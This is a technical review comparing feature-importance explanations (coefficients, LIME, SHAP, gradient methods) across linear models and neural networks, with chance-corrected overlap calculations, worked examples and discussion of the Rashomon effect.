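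The models generally looked more alike with LIME and SHAP than with built-in importance, most clearly with LIME. Lai and colleagues suggest that this is because LIME depends only on a model's outputs, so differences in how the models work inside don't affect it. The mix of parts of speech in the LIME and SHAP lists was also closer to that of the texts as a whole, which may be part of the reason. If LIME tends to pick ordinary words for every model, the lists will overlap more even when the models rely on different evidence.

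Using a different explanation method on the same model also changed the feature lists, most of all for the deep networks. The lists from LIME and SHAP were not consistently more similar to each other than to the lists from built-in importance.

#### What the deep networks' lists contained

The important words varied more from text to text for the LSTM and BERT than for the SVM and XGBoost. Lai and colleagues think this may partly explain the low similarity, since a model whose important words keep changing is less likely to match one whose important words stay mostly the same. As they had expected, adjectives mattered more for judging sentiment than for detecting deception. Pronouns, which earlier research had linked to deception, were not always important, and the LSTM's attention favoured nouns on that task.

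These built-in results are based on attention weights. BERT has many of these, so Lai and colleagues averaged the 12 sets in its final layer for the marker at the start of the text. The final-layer weights agreed with the SVM better than those from the first layer, although that final layer wasn't always the best. Low agreement between coefficients and attention may therefore partly reflect the choice of layer, or attention may be a poor guide to what the network used.

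Lai and colleagues gave LIME the SVM's predicted class instead of its score, so LIME's word lists for the SVM may not reflect the SVM's true contributions. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that when LIME explains a linear model's score, it returns approximately the coefficient multiplied by the word's TF-IDF value (a word count that gives more weight to words found in few documents), up to a constant. LIME should therefore come close to recovering a linear model's own contributions when it is given the score, but the proof doesn't cover the predicted class. The SVM's LIME lists may resemble the networks' lists more or less than the SVM's true contributions do.

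#### Coefficients against LIME on the deep networks

The main comparisons in Lai and colleagues' paper vary either the model or the explanation method, but not both, so they don't show how well the SVM's coefficients match LIME or SHAP on a deep network. The only direct evidence is the burrito review, for which they print each model's built-in and LIME lists. The table counts the words each model's top ten shares with the SVM's.

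| Compared with the SVM | Built-in importance for both | LIME for both | SVM coefficients and LIME on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| LSTM | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| BERT | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Two lists of words drawn at random from this review would share 1.8 words on average. BERT's LIME list and the list from the SVM's coefficients share only two, "fresh" and "favorite", so their overlap is no evidence of agreement. When LIME explains both models, the lists share three words, an overlap that would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. One review is too little to support a general conclusion, but this one is consistent with the broader finding that the SVM agrees more with XGBoost than with a deep network. It also suggests that average agreement might have been lower if the comparison had used coefficients for one model and LIME for the other.

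### Does agreement improve with longer lists?

Lai and colleagues found no consistent trend in similarity as k increased. Similarity mostly rose with k on SST, rose or stayed level on Yelp, and varied on the deception task. They had expected the most agreement at small k because they assumed all models would identify the most important words.

The rise on SST needs to be checked against chance because the sentences average only 20 tokens. If all 20 are distinct words, two random one-word lists have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.05, and two random five-word lists average 0.15. Similarity can therefore triple from k = 1 to k = 5 by chance alone.

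A common approximation can understate the chance level of agreement when k is small. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which compares scores for the internal features of language models, estimates this level as k/(2N − k), where N is the number of available features. With N = 20, the formula gives 0.14 at k = 5, which is close to the exact value, but 0.026 at k = 1, about half the exact value of 0.05.

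However, chance doesn't explain every possible rise. The next table shows the Jaccard similarity to expect on a 20-word sentence if the corrected index, which measures overlap beyond chance, is the same at both list lengths. Except in the first row, the values at k = 5 are approximate because they depend on how much the overlap varies between sentences.

| Corrected index at both lengths | Jaccard similarity at k = 1 | Jaccard similarity at k = 5 |
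|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | about 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | about 0.33 |

For two models that barely agree, such as XGBoost and the LSTM with built-in importance, chance alone would raise similarity as more top words are compared. Chance would barely change the similarity of models that agree moderately, so a clear rise would mean that they agree better on the top five words than on the single top word.

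The row can be flat even though chance overlap increases with k, because Jaccard similarity penalises partial matches, which can't occur at k = 1. For the same reason, a level curve on Yelp doesn't mean that overlap is constant. An average Jaccard similarity of 0.30 corresponds to an overlap of 0.30 at k = 1 but about 0.46 at k = 10.

Agreement can also fall and then rise as more top-ranked words are compared. *PLEX* (2025) compares two explanation methods on one text classifier and reports average overlaps of nearly 80% for the top word, 55% for the top two and around 50% for the top three, with a steady increase after that. At least some of that increase is inevitable in short sentences, because longer lists eventually include every word.

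#### Longer texts

Similarity was usually lower for longer texts, and this relationship became stronger as k grew. Lai and colleagues had predicted the first result, but chance alone would produce both. At k = 10, two random lists overlap by 0.18 on average in a text of 55 distinct words and by 0.09 in a text of 110. At k = 1, the difference is only 0.009. Testing whether the models really disagree more about long texts would require correcting each text's overlap for its chance level.

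Agreement was higher on texts with more varied vocabulary, measured as the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, although the researchers had expected it to be lower. Short texts repeat fewer words, and on Yelp this ratio had a correlation of −0.92 with length, so the result is mostly the effect of length again.

### Same prediction, different words

Lai and colleagues compared the words that were important to the SVM and the LSTM, both on texts where the two models predicted the same class and on texts where they didn't. On SST, the important words were generally more similar when the predictions matched. On the deception task they were less similar with all three methods, and on Yelp they were less similar with LIME. The researchers conclude that models can agree for different reasons and also disagree for different reasons.

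The finding that similarity was lower when the models agreed may be partly noise. The deception test set contained 240 reviews, of which the SVM misclassified about 33 and the LSTM about 28. With two classes, the models disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so they disagreed on at most about 61 reviews. An average over so few reviews is weak evidence of a difference.

The result is less surprising than it seems because the lists ignore signs, so two models can have the same ten words on their lists and still make opposite predictions. For example, a review that praises the food and complains about the service contains strong positive and negative words. Both models' lists may include all of them, but each model's prediction depends on which side it weighs more heavily.

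### Predicting age from brain scans

In a brain-age study of 2,170 healthy people, Lombardi and colleagues found an overlap of around 70% between the top ten features of a linear model and a deep network. The linear model was a Lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty), and the network had four hidden layers.

The network's ranking came from the Gedeon method, not from LIME, SHAP or gradients. This method calculates each input's importance from the weights that connect the inputs to the first two hidden layers. It ignores the last two hidden layers, the output layer and which units are active for a particular person, so an input could have large weights at the start of the network but little effect on the predicted age. The 70% figure therefore comes from comparing coefficients with the network's weights, and a ranking based on the network's outputs might have given a different result.

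As in the freight study, the published rankings were unusually stable. Lombardi and colleagues trained each model 100 times on different parts of the data and combined the resulting rankings, favouring features that consistently ranked higher than chance would predict. Rankings from single training runs would probably have matched less well.

A second linear model makes the high overlap harder to interpret. The researchers also trained a linear support vector regression, a version of the SVM that predicts a number, and ranked its features by repeatedly removing the weakest. The network's top ten features overlapped less with this model's than with the Lasso's. Since the two linear models don't match the network equally well, linearity can't be the whole explanation, and the penalty and the ranking procedure must matter too.

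Paired brain regions may partly explain why the overlap between the network and the Lasso fell for the top 20 and top 30 features. At least 14 of the network's top 30 features are left and right versions of the same measurement, such as the volumes of the left and right thalamus. When two inputs are strongly correlated, the Lasso often keeps one and shrinks the other's coefficient to zero, while a network can use both. The two models could therefore rely on the same anatomy but have different top features.

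Lombardi and colleagues suggest that the shared top ten features may explain why the Lasso was the second most accurate model. Its average error on people outside the training data was 5.8 years, compared with 4.6 for the network. The network's advantage may come from features further down its list or from better use of the top ten.

### Counting shared words in student reports

Ravikiran (2020), in *Finding Black Cat in a Coal Cellar*, reports even higher agreement for a small text classification task, which sorted sentences from student reports into four types, such as findings and reasons. One SVM received TF-IDF values for words and pairs of words, and another received features from a BERT model not trained further on this task. Ravikiran explained both with LIME and counted the shared words by hand. The shared fraction was 0.82, or 0.81 when the first SVM used plain word counts.

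Both final classifiers were linear, but the second used BERT to turn sentences into features, so this is a reasonable comparison between a linear text model and a deep one. LIME produced both lists, so the comparison doesn't use coefficients. Neither system was very accurate, with the SVM classifying 57% to 59% of sentences correctly using TF-IDF features and 56% to 60% using BERT features.

The agreement figure is reported without k or a chance level, and the sentences were short. In Ravikiran's example of similar explanations, all nine words in BERT's list appear somewhere in the TF-IDF list. But the TF-IDF list covers 11 different words, because many of its entries are pairs. If the sentence contains few other words, almost any list for BERT would have matched.

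In the example of dissimilar explanations, seven of the eight different words in BERT's list also appear in the TF-IDF list, so a count of shared words would show high agreement here too. But "the", "performance", "agent", "increased" and "a" have individual scores in both lists, and all except "the" have opposite signs. Unless the two explanations refer to different classes, the models used mostly the same words in opposite ways. A figure of 0.82 for shared words therefore doesn't rule out substantial disagreement.

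### Coefficients beside explanations

Recent studies that directly compare linear-model coefficients with post-hoc explanations of a neural network are hard to find. The closest is *Real-World fNIRS-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), which uses near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the brain and tell whether a person is active or resting. It ranks features by coefficients for logistic regression and a linear SVM, and by SHAP for a neural network. All three models were about 96% accurate, so accuracy would not explain any difference in their rankings.

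The study describes the agreement only in words. The linear models relied on the size, peak and slope of signals from oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood. SHAP highlighted the slope of the oxygen-rich signal at three sensors and the level of the oxygen-poor signal at another. The study reports broadly similar physiological indicators across models, with slight variations for the neural network. However, its summary of the SHAP results covers five models, only one of which is a neural network.

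Other studies produce some of the rankings that a direct comparison needs. *A Comparative Analysis of Gene Expression Profiling by Statistical and Machine Learning* (2024) ranks genes by logistic regression weights and by integrated gradients on neural networks, after standardising the gene measurements so that the weights are comparable. *Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) plots feature importance for logistic regression and a neural network side by side but, like the freight study, uses SHAP for both.

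Descriptions in words can make agreement look stronger than it is, because they group similar features together. In the blood-oxygen study, every sensor has its own slope. A linear model and a network could both fit the description "slopes matter most" even if their top-ten slopes came from different sensors and they shared no top-ten features.

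## How much disagreement comes from the explanation method?

Researchers measure how much disagreement the explanation method causes by keeping one trained model fixed and changing only the method. Linear models are a good starting point because researchers can calculate each feature's contribution exactly.

### Explaining a logistic regression

*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) tested the explanation methods LIME, Kernel SHAP and local permutation importance on 20 datasets. LIME and Kernel SHAP used 5,000 samples per explanation. Local permutation importance replaces one input's value with the values it takes in other cases and averages the change in the output. All three methods explained the log-odds of a logistic regression. The researchers took an input's true contribution to be its coefficient times its value, w·x,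 and calculated the Spearman correlation between the true ranking and each method's ranking, ignoring signs. They repeated the test with naive Bayes, a classifier whose log-odds is also a sum of one term per input.

| Correlation with the true ranking | LIME | SHAP | Local permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, average | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression, lowest and highest dataset | 0.05 to 0.81 | −0.30 to 0.90 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
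| Naive Bayes, average | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Naive Bayes, lowest and highest dataset | −0.26 to 0.91 | 0.03 to 0.89 | 0.30 to 0.90 |

No method was consistently best. For logistic regression, local permutation importance had the highest correlation on nine datasets, SHAP on six and LIME on five. LIME came first on average when the researchers compared scores instead of ranks. When they rescaled the inputs with robust scaling, which normally uses the median and the spread of the middle half of the data, SHAP's average rose to 0.62 while the other two fell to about 0.3. The models' accuracy hardly changed.

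These correlations are surprisingly low for such simple models. Balfaqih and Arief got 1.000 when they checked Kernel SHAP on a logistic regression. The two results are compatible because the studies compared SHAP against different standards.

### Contributions measured from zero or from the average

Balfaqih and Arief compared Kernel SHAP's output with the exact formula, w(x − mean). Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues compared it with w·x. Suppose a model has two inputs, both with a coefficient of 1. A case has the values 10 and 2, and the averages are 9.5 and 0. The contributions are then 10 and 2 by the first formula below, but 0.5 and 2 by the second:

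- w·x puts the first input on top
- w(x − mean) puts the second input on top

Both calculations are correct, but the order flips because the first formula measures each contribution from zero and the second measures it from the average case.

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues defend w·x as the only decomposition that the model uses. However, w·x depends on where each input's zero is set. Recording the first input as its distance above 9 would make its value 1 and its average 0.5. Adjusting the model's constant would keep every prediction the same, but w·x would give 1 and 2 and rank the second input first. SHAP would still give 0.5 and 2.

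The choice of formula explains only part of the low correlations. The researchers had standardised the numeric inputs, which sets their averages to zero and makes w·x and SHAP equal for those inputs. The two formulas still differ for yes/no columns. In one of the paper's examples, a model has two yes/no inputs, each with a coefficient of 0.422, and a case has only the first. w·x gives contributions of 0.422 and 0. If each input is present in half of all cases, SHAP gives 0.211 and −0.211, which tie when signs are ignored. Coding a category as ten columns increases the disagreement, because w·x gives nine of them a score of exactly zero and SHAP usually doesn't.

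Some of the results fit this explanation. SHAP's correlations were between 0.79 and 0.90 on the iris, diabetes and banknote data, which have only numeric inputs. But the correlation was 0.24 on a spam email dataset, whose inputs are also all numeric. Robust scaling, which can leave averages well away from zero, should have lowered SHAP's correlations, but it raised them.

When the log-odds is a weighted sum, replacing an input's value x with its values from all other cases changes the output by w(mean − x) on average, where w is the input's weight. This is the SHAP value with its sign reversed. Local permutation importance and SHAP should therefore rank inputs identically by absolute score if they use the same background data, and any disagreement must then have another cause. The same holds for naive Bayes, because each term in its log-odds depends on only one input.

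For naive Bayes, the two correlations match to three decimal places on three of the datasets. But for logistic regression on the insurance data, they are 0.60 and −0.30. That gap is too large to come from the definitions of the two methods, and it probably comes from the choice of background data or from how the software estimated the SHAP values. The average of 0.40 is therefore not a good measure of how well correctly calculated SHAP values describe a linear model.

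Explanations can also recover the correct ranking when the explained model is a network that has learned a linear relationship. Alabdallah and colleagues simulated survival times for 50,000 people, whose risk depended on three inputs with weights of 0.44, 0.66 and 0.88. SHAP recovered the order of the weights from a deep network. A different network, designed to add up a separate function of each input, predicted equally well, but its built-in explanation ranked the inputs in the wrong order. This was an easy test, because three inputs have only six possible orders.

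### Why methods differ more on a curved function

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common explanation methods all approximate the model with a linear function in some neighbourhood of the case. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and in whether they match the model's outputs or its slopes.

Besides LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, the eight include the plain gradient and four related methods:

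- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the case with random noise added.
- C-LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for such noisy copies.
- Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the input's value.
- Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records the change in the output.

The table shows what each method returns for a linear model, along with its scores for the example with values of 10 and 2. The last row adds the usual form of SHAP, which replaces features with values from the data instead of zero.

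| Method | Where it examines the model | Result for a linear model | Scores in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Very close to the case | w | 1 and 1 |
| SmoothGrad, C-LIME | Copies with random noise added | w | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Copies scaled down towards zero | w·x | 10 and 2 |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion | Copies with some features set to zero | w·x | 10 and 2 |
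| Kernel SHAP with background data | Copies with some features replaced by values from other cases | w(x − mean) | 0.5 and 2 |

Han and colleagues confirmed the first four rows on a linear regression that predicts life expectancy and a logistic regression that predicts whether borrowers repay on time. Scores matched between methods in the same group but not across groups. Even on a linear model, an explanation can differ from the coefficients simply because it measures something else.

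On a curved function, methods within a group can disagree as well. Take the earlier function with one ReLU and add a second input, b, with a constant slope of 0.2:

f(a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a) + 0.2b

The table gives the scores for a case with a = 2 and b = 1, where the output no longer rises with a.

| Method | Score for a | Score for b | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.2 | b |
| SmoothGrad, noise with a standard deviation of 1 | 0.16 | 0.2 | b |
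| SmoothGrad, noise with a standard deviation of 2 | 0.31 | 0.2 | a |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 | 0.2 | a |

With more noise, SmoothGrad samples more points where the output still rises with a, so changing only the amount of noise changes its ranking. All four rows are calculated correctly. On a linear function, the amount of noise would make no difference because the slope is the same everywhere.

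Han and colleagues also prove that however well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. Here d is the smallest worst-case error that any single linear function could achieve over all inputs. It is zero for a linear model, so one explanation can be right everywhere, but it is large for a strongly curved model, so no linear explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood. The theorem doesn't imply that the neighbourhoods people care about will conflict, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the problem in practice.

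#### Can a test pick the best method?

Tests that change the input depend on neighbourhoods in the same way. On a network that predicts life expectancy, Han and colleagues changed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how little the prediction moved. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added a little noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

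Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, found a similar pattern when explaining BERT's predictions about the sentiment of single sentences. Occlusion did better when they deleted each method's top-ranked words, which reduced the model's score by 0.50 on average for occlusion and 0.37 for the gradient. The gradient did better when they measured the smallest change to the numerical representation of those words that would flip the prediction, because a change of 0.55 was enough for the gradient's words, compared with 0.66 for occlusion's. Each method did better on the test that resembled it, since occlusion works by deleting words and the gradient describes the effect of small changes.

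### Six methods on the same models

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology or financial companies in the United States. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree.

The researchers then measured the disagreement among six explanation methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They used four datasets and, by their count, eight models. Two of the datasets are tables. One records seven features of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the other records 20 features of 1,000 loan applicants. On each table they trained a logistic regression, a network with four hidden layers and two kinds of tree ensemble.

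For the network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Sampling error can't explain all of this disagreement. With seven features there are only 128 possible feature sets, so Kernel SHAP could use all of them and return exact Shapley values. For the other methods that need samples, the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably.

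#### Logistic regression and the network

The methods also disagreed about logistic regression, but on both tables they disagreed about the network to a similar or greater degree, whichever measure and list length the researchers used. The researchers suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity, which fits the argument about curved functions. The evidence is limited to one network per table, and neither network was more accurate than logistic regression. Both models were 84% accurate on the defendants, while on the loan applicants the network was 70% accurate and logistic regression was 74% accurate.

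For both kinds of model, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. The first pair corresponds to w and the second to w·x. Much of the disagreement about these models therefore comes from methods that measure different quantities, and it would remain if the network were perfectly linear.

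#### The effect of list length

Rank agreement, the share of positions that hold the same feature in both top-k lists, fell as k increased, so the methods agreed more about the first positions than about later ones. Chance can't explain the drop, because a random ranking of d features has a 1/d chance of matching at any given position, regardless of k.

However, chance may explain part of the difference between the two tables. Rank agreement was lower for the loan applicants, but the agreement expected by chance is also lower with their 20 features (0.05) than with the other table's seven (0.14).

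#### Text and images

For an LSTM that sorts news by topic, Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words from each explanation method, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Overlap was higher, reaching 0.61 between gradient and gradient × input, against about 0.25 by chance. Rank correlations with the other methods were 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME and 0.2 to 0.4 for Kernel SHAP.

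On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had an overlap of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Both methods scored whole regions of each picture, such as an object or the background, and there are usually only a few regions to rank. The gradient methods scored individual pixels, and the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was only 0.001. What counts as a feature can therefore matter as much as which method is used.

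In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) applied four explanation methods to language models that summarise news, using 500 articles from each of two collections. The methods disagreed substantially about which sentences mattered. To give the methods less text to explain at once, Aswani and Shetty split each article into segments on related subjects and explained a separate summary of each segment, which significantly reduced the disagreement.

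Part of this improvement may be due to chance. The expected overlap between two random lists of three sentences is 0.15 in an article of 20 sentences but 0.60 in a segment of five. The models also wrote new summaries for the segments, so the methods were explaining different outputs than they had for the full articles.

#### How people choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies. For each pair of methods, the researchers picked the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation. Even so, participants said in 68% of their answers that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

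When explanations disagreed and Kernel SHAP was one of the options, participants chose it 67% of the time, compared with 7% for gradient × input. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or recency, and another third concerned which explanation better matched intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, which may not be faithful.

### When methods agree about a network

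Different explanation methods can rank a network's inputs similarly. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers on each of five tabular datasets with 8 to 14 inputs. They ranked the inputs by main effect, the part of the output that depends on one input alone, and compared these rankings with those from Kernel SHAP and from DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP designed for networks. The average Spearman correlation was 0.93 for each comparison.

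The importance scores they published also make it possible to calculate overlap at k. The table gives averages over the five datasets.

| Rankings of the same network | Overlap at 3 | Overlap at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP and DeepSHAP | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Main effects and Kernel SHAP | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Chance level | 0.32 | 0.53 |

All three methods measure contributions relative to an average, so they avoid the difference between w·x and w(x − mean). The networks were also close to additive. Main effects, with pairwise interactions added for three of the datasets, reproduced between 88% and 99% of the variation in their outputs. The rankings are global, averaged over up to 5,000 cases, which can hide disagreements about individual cases. Ferrere and colleagues note that the correlations don't show that the local explanations are equivalent.

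The largest difference was in the bicycle rental data. The second input, which appears to be the day of the week, received 2% of the total importance by main effect but 10% by Kernel SHAP, probably because the day mostly changes which hours are busy. SHAP divides this interaction between the hour and the day, while the main effects leave it out.

### Exact SHAP values

Approximation error may explain why SHAP disagrees with another method, but it isn't always the cause. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses Shapley values to estimate how strongly each variable distorts an estimate of cause and effect. In simulated data with 11 variables, exact and approximate values gave the same main ranking. Over ten repeated approximations, the variables that caused distortion stayed among the highest ranks. The gap between these variables and the rest was wide, so a small error could not easily reorder them,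 and features with similar importance would be a harder test.

Exact values can still disagree with another reasonable definition of importance. Létoffé and colleagues give the example of a model with two yes/no inputs. The output is 1 whenever the first input is 1. If the first input is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. When both inputs are 1, the first guarantees the output by itself, so one would expect it to get all the credit.

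SHAP gives it none. If all four combinations are equally common, the expected outputs are:

- 0.75 when neither input is known
- 1 when only the first is known
- 1.25 when only the second is known
- 1 when both are known

Revealing the first input raises the expected output by 0.25 if that input is revealed first and lowers the output by 0.25 if it is revealed second, so its average effect is zero. Revealing the second input raises the expected output by 0.5 if that input is revealed first and leaves the output unchanged if it is revealed second, so its average effect is 0.25.

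Létoffé and colleagues call this result misleading, and it is if a reader takes the score to show which input guarantees the prediction. SHAP instead measures how the inputs moved the output from its average of 0.75 to 1. In a linear model with independent inputs, each input's contribution is the same whatever order the inputs are revealed in, so the steps can't cancel out in this way.

The nuSHAP tool defines importance by such guarantees, and its rankings differ from SHAP's even for logistic regression. The mean RBO between the two rankings was 0.37 on census data and 0.53 on an artificial dataset, where two identical rankings would score about 0.97. The SHAP values for the logistic regressions came from the SHAP package's exact calculation, so the low agreement comes much more from the difference between the two definitions than from approximation error.

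### Separating the method from the model

A comparison between coefficients and a network's explanation therefore needs the control mentioned earlier, which is to apply the same explanation method to the linear model, with the same background data and number of samples. Three comparisons then separate the possible causes of disagreement:

1. Compare the linear model's explanation with the exact values that the method should return, such as w(x − mean) for SHAP. A mismatch points to an error in the calculation or too few samples.
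2. Compare the same explanation with the ranking by coefficients. If the first check succeeded, any disagreement here comes from the different definitions of importance.
3. Compare the linear model's explanation with the network's. Disagreement here comes from the models, or from the method being less accurate on the network.

The second comparison gives a realistic standard for the overlap between the coefficients and the network's explanation. Meeting that standard doesn't prove that the two models are alike, since the shared features may differ between comparisons. The third comparison is the better guide to whether the models are alike.

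Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues argue that a method which fails on a simple model is very unlikely to work on a complex one. But a method that works on a linear model may still fail on a network, because some problems, such as SmoothGrad's sensitivity to the amount of noise, arise only on curved functions. Researchers should therefore also repeat the network's explanation with several reasonable settings, such as different noise levels or background samples, and report how much the top-k list changes.

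## Can equally accurate models rely on different features?

Two models can predict equally well while using different inputs, and correct explanations will then rank the features differently. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a Rashomon set as every model of a chosen type whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model, where the analyst chooses ε. If a linear model and a deep network both predict about as well as anything can, low overlap between their rankings may only mean that the data allow more than one way to predict the outcome.

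### Two copies of one feature

Suppose a dataset on house prices records floor area twice, in square metres and in square feet. After standardising, the two columns are identical, so a model can give them any two weights that add up to the same total without changing its predictions. Suppose that total is 1.0, and the other features are the building's age, with a weight of 0.7, and its distance from a station, with a weight of 0.6 (ignoring signs).

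In a linear model with an L2 penalty (ridge regularisation), the penalty determines how the model divides the total weight between the two features. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a penalty of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while weights of 1 and 0 give a penalty of 1, so the model favours the equal split. An L1 penalty is 1 in both cases and doesn't favour any split.

A network can split the weight unequally between two identical columns. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss, and identical columns have identical effects. The weights from the two columns to a hidden unit therefore change by the same amount at every step, so any difference between their random starting values remains. If those values are small, the split will be nearly equal. Large starting values, or a step that discards inputs before training, can leave the network relying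 mostly or entirely on one column.

| Feature | Linear model with L2 penalty | Network that uses one column |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area in square metres | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Floor area in square feet | 0.5 | 0 |
| Age of building | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Distance from station | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The linear model ranks age first and distance second, while the network ranks floor area first and age second. The top-k overlap is 0 at k = 1 and 0.5 at k = 2, and 0.5 is the overlap expected by chance when picking two of four features. Yet the models make the same prediction for every house, and each ranking is faithful to its model.

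### Grouping correlated features

The contributions of the two floor-area columns add up to 1.0 in both models. With the columns combined, both models rank area first, age second and distance third, so the overlap is 1 at every k. Combining them leaves only three features, which raises the chance level at k = 2 from 0.50 to 0.67, but the corrected index still rises from 0 to 1. As with the columns of a category, the signed contributions must be added up for each case before taking the absolute value of the sum.

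Grouping near-copies of a measurement can also lower the overlap, because agreement on that measurement then counts only once. For example, if two top-10 lists share five near-copies of one measurement and nothing else, their overlap is 0.5. After grouping, each list has six entries and they share one, so the overlap is 0.17.

Real features are rarely exact copies, so researchers have to decide how strong a correlation justifies grouping. A formula for the Rashomon set of linear regression, given by Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, shows what is at stake. For two standardised features with correlation r, moving an amount δ of weight from one to the other raises the mean squared error of the best-fitting model by

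2(1 − r)δ²

Suppose the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the outcome is also standardised, and the analyst accepts an increase in error of 0.01, which is 1% of the outcome's variance.

| Correlation | Most weight that can move | Weights after moving it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 and 0.47 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.46 and 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.28 and 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | −0.11 and 1.11 |

In this example, the order can reverse once the correlation exceeds 0.5. At 0.99, even the sign of a weight can change. Laberge and colleagues suspected that correlated features would make explanations less certain, so they kept only one feature from each pair with a rank correlation above 0.55 when they modelled house prices. Dropping a feature is simpler than grouping, but explanations then attribute the importance of both features to the one that remains.

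### How far can a feature's importance range?

Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature by scrambling that feature's values across cases:

model reliance = loss with the feature scrambled / original loss

A value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means scrambling it doubles the loss. In the house-price example, scrambling a column with weight w adds 2w² to the mean squared error. If the original error is 0.5, reliance on the square-metre column is 2 for the linear model and 5 for the network. It would be 1 for a network that used only the square-foot column. Scrambling both columns together gives a reliance of 5 for all three models.

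Fisher and colleagues use the term model class reliance for the range of a feature's importance across a Rashomon set, a group of models with nearly equal accuracy. They calculated this range for flexible models that imitate COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, and concluded that race and sex were probably not the dominant factors in the score. Their method works for linear models and some nonlinear ones, but they left neural networks as an open problem.

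More recent work covers larger and more varied sets of models, and *CASHomon Sets* (2026) includes several types of model at once. Among near-optimal decision trees alone, the importance of two features that appear to describe prior offences ranged from 0 (least important) to 1 (most important). For one of these features, importance was near 0 or 1 in most trees but between 0.25 and 0.6 in many models in the mixed set. A range calculated for one type of model may therefore be a poor guide to another.

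In linear models with few non-zero coefficients, one feature can replace another entirely. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) finds many near-optimal models of this kind for the same data, and some use feature 599 instead of feature 600. The two features have similar importance scores, which suggests that they are nearly interchangeable.

### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

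In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news articles. They gave every network for a given dataset the same design and the same examples in the same order, to isolate the effect of random starting weights. They then kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

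| Data | Features | Networks kept | Mean accuracy | Length of top-k list | Chance level of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | about 43 words per text | 20 | 0.91 | 11 | about 0.26 |
| Types of dry bean | 16 | 99 | 0.89 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 100 | 0.95 | 8 | 0.27 |
| Radar signals | 34 | 51 | 0.86 | 8 | 0.24 |

The networks made almost the same predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between two networks' output probabilities was 0.03 for the news articles and as low as 0.002 for breast cancer. But their top-k lists differed substantially for nearly every combination of dataset and explanation method, and some pairs of networks differed far more than others. The five methods included the gradient and integrated gradients, which use no random sampling, so noise in the explanations is unlikely to account for the whole result.

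Müller and colleagues show the differences between feature lists as histograms, without a chance level for comparison. Two random lists would differ in about three quarters of their features. Near-duplicate features probably also contributed to the differences. The breast cancer data, for example, include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which are almost the same measurement.

Rankings can be even less stable when there are far more features than samples. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, studied networks that detect influenza infection in human lung cells from thousands of proteins, lipids and other molecules. One dataset had only 60 samples. Each type of molecule had its own branch of the network, and the researchers used SHAP to rank the molecules.

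The researchers trained each network design ten times. The runs differed only in their starting weights and in which units were randomly switched off during training. Some molecules that ranked high in one run fell below the median in another. Even those with the best average ranks sometimes dropped to the middle of the list.

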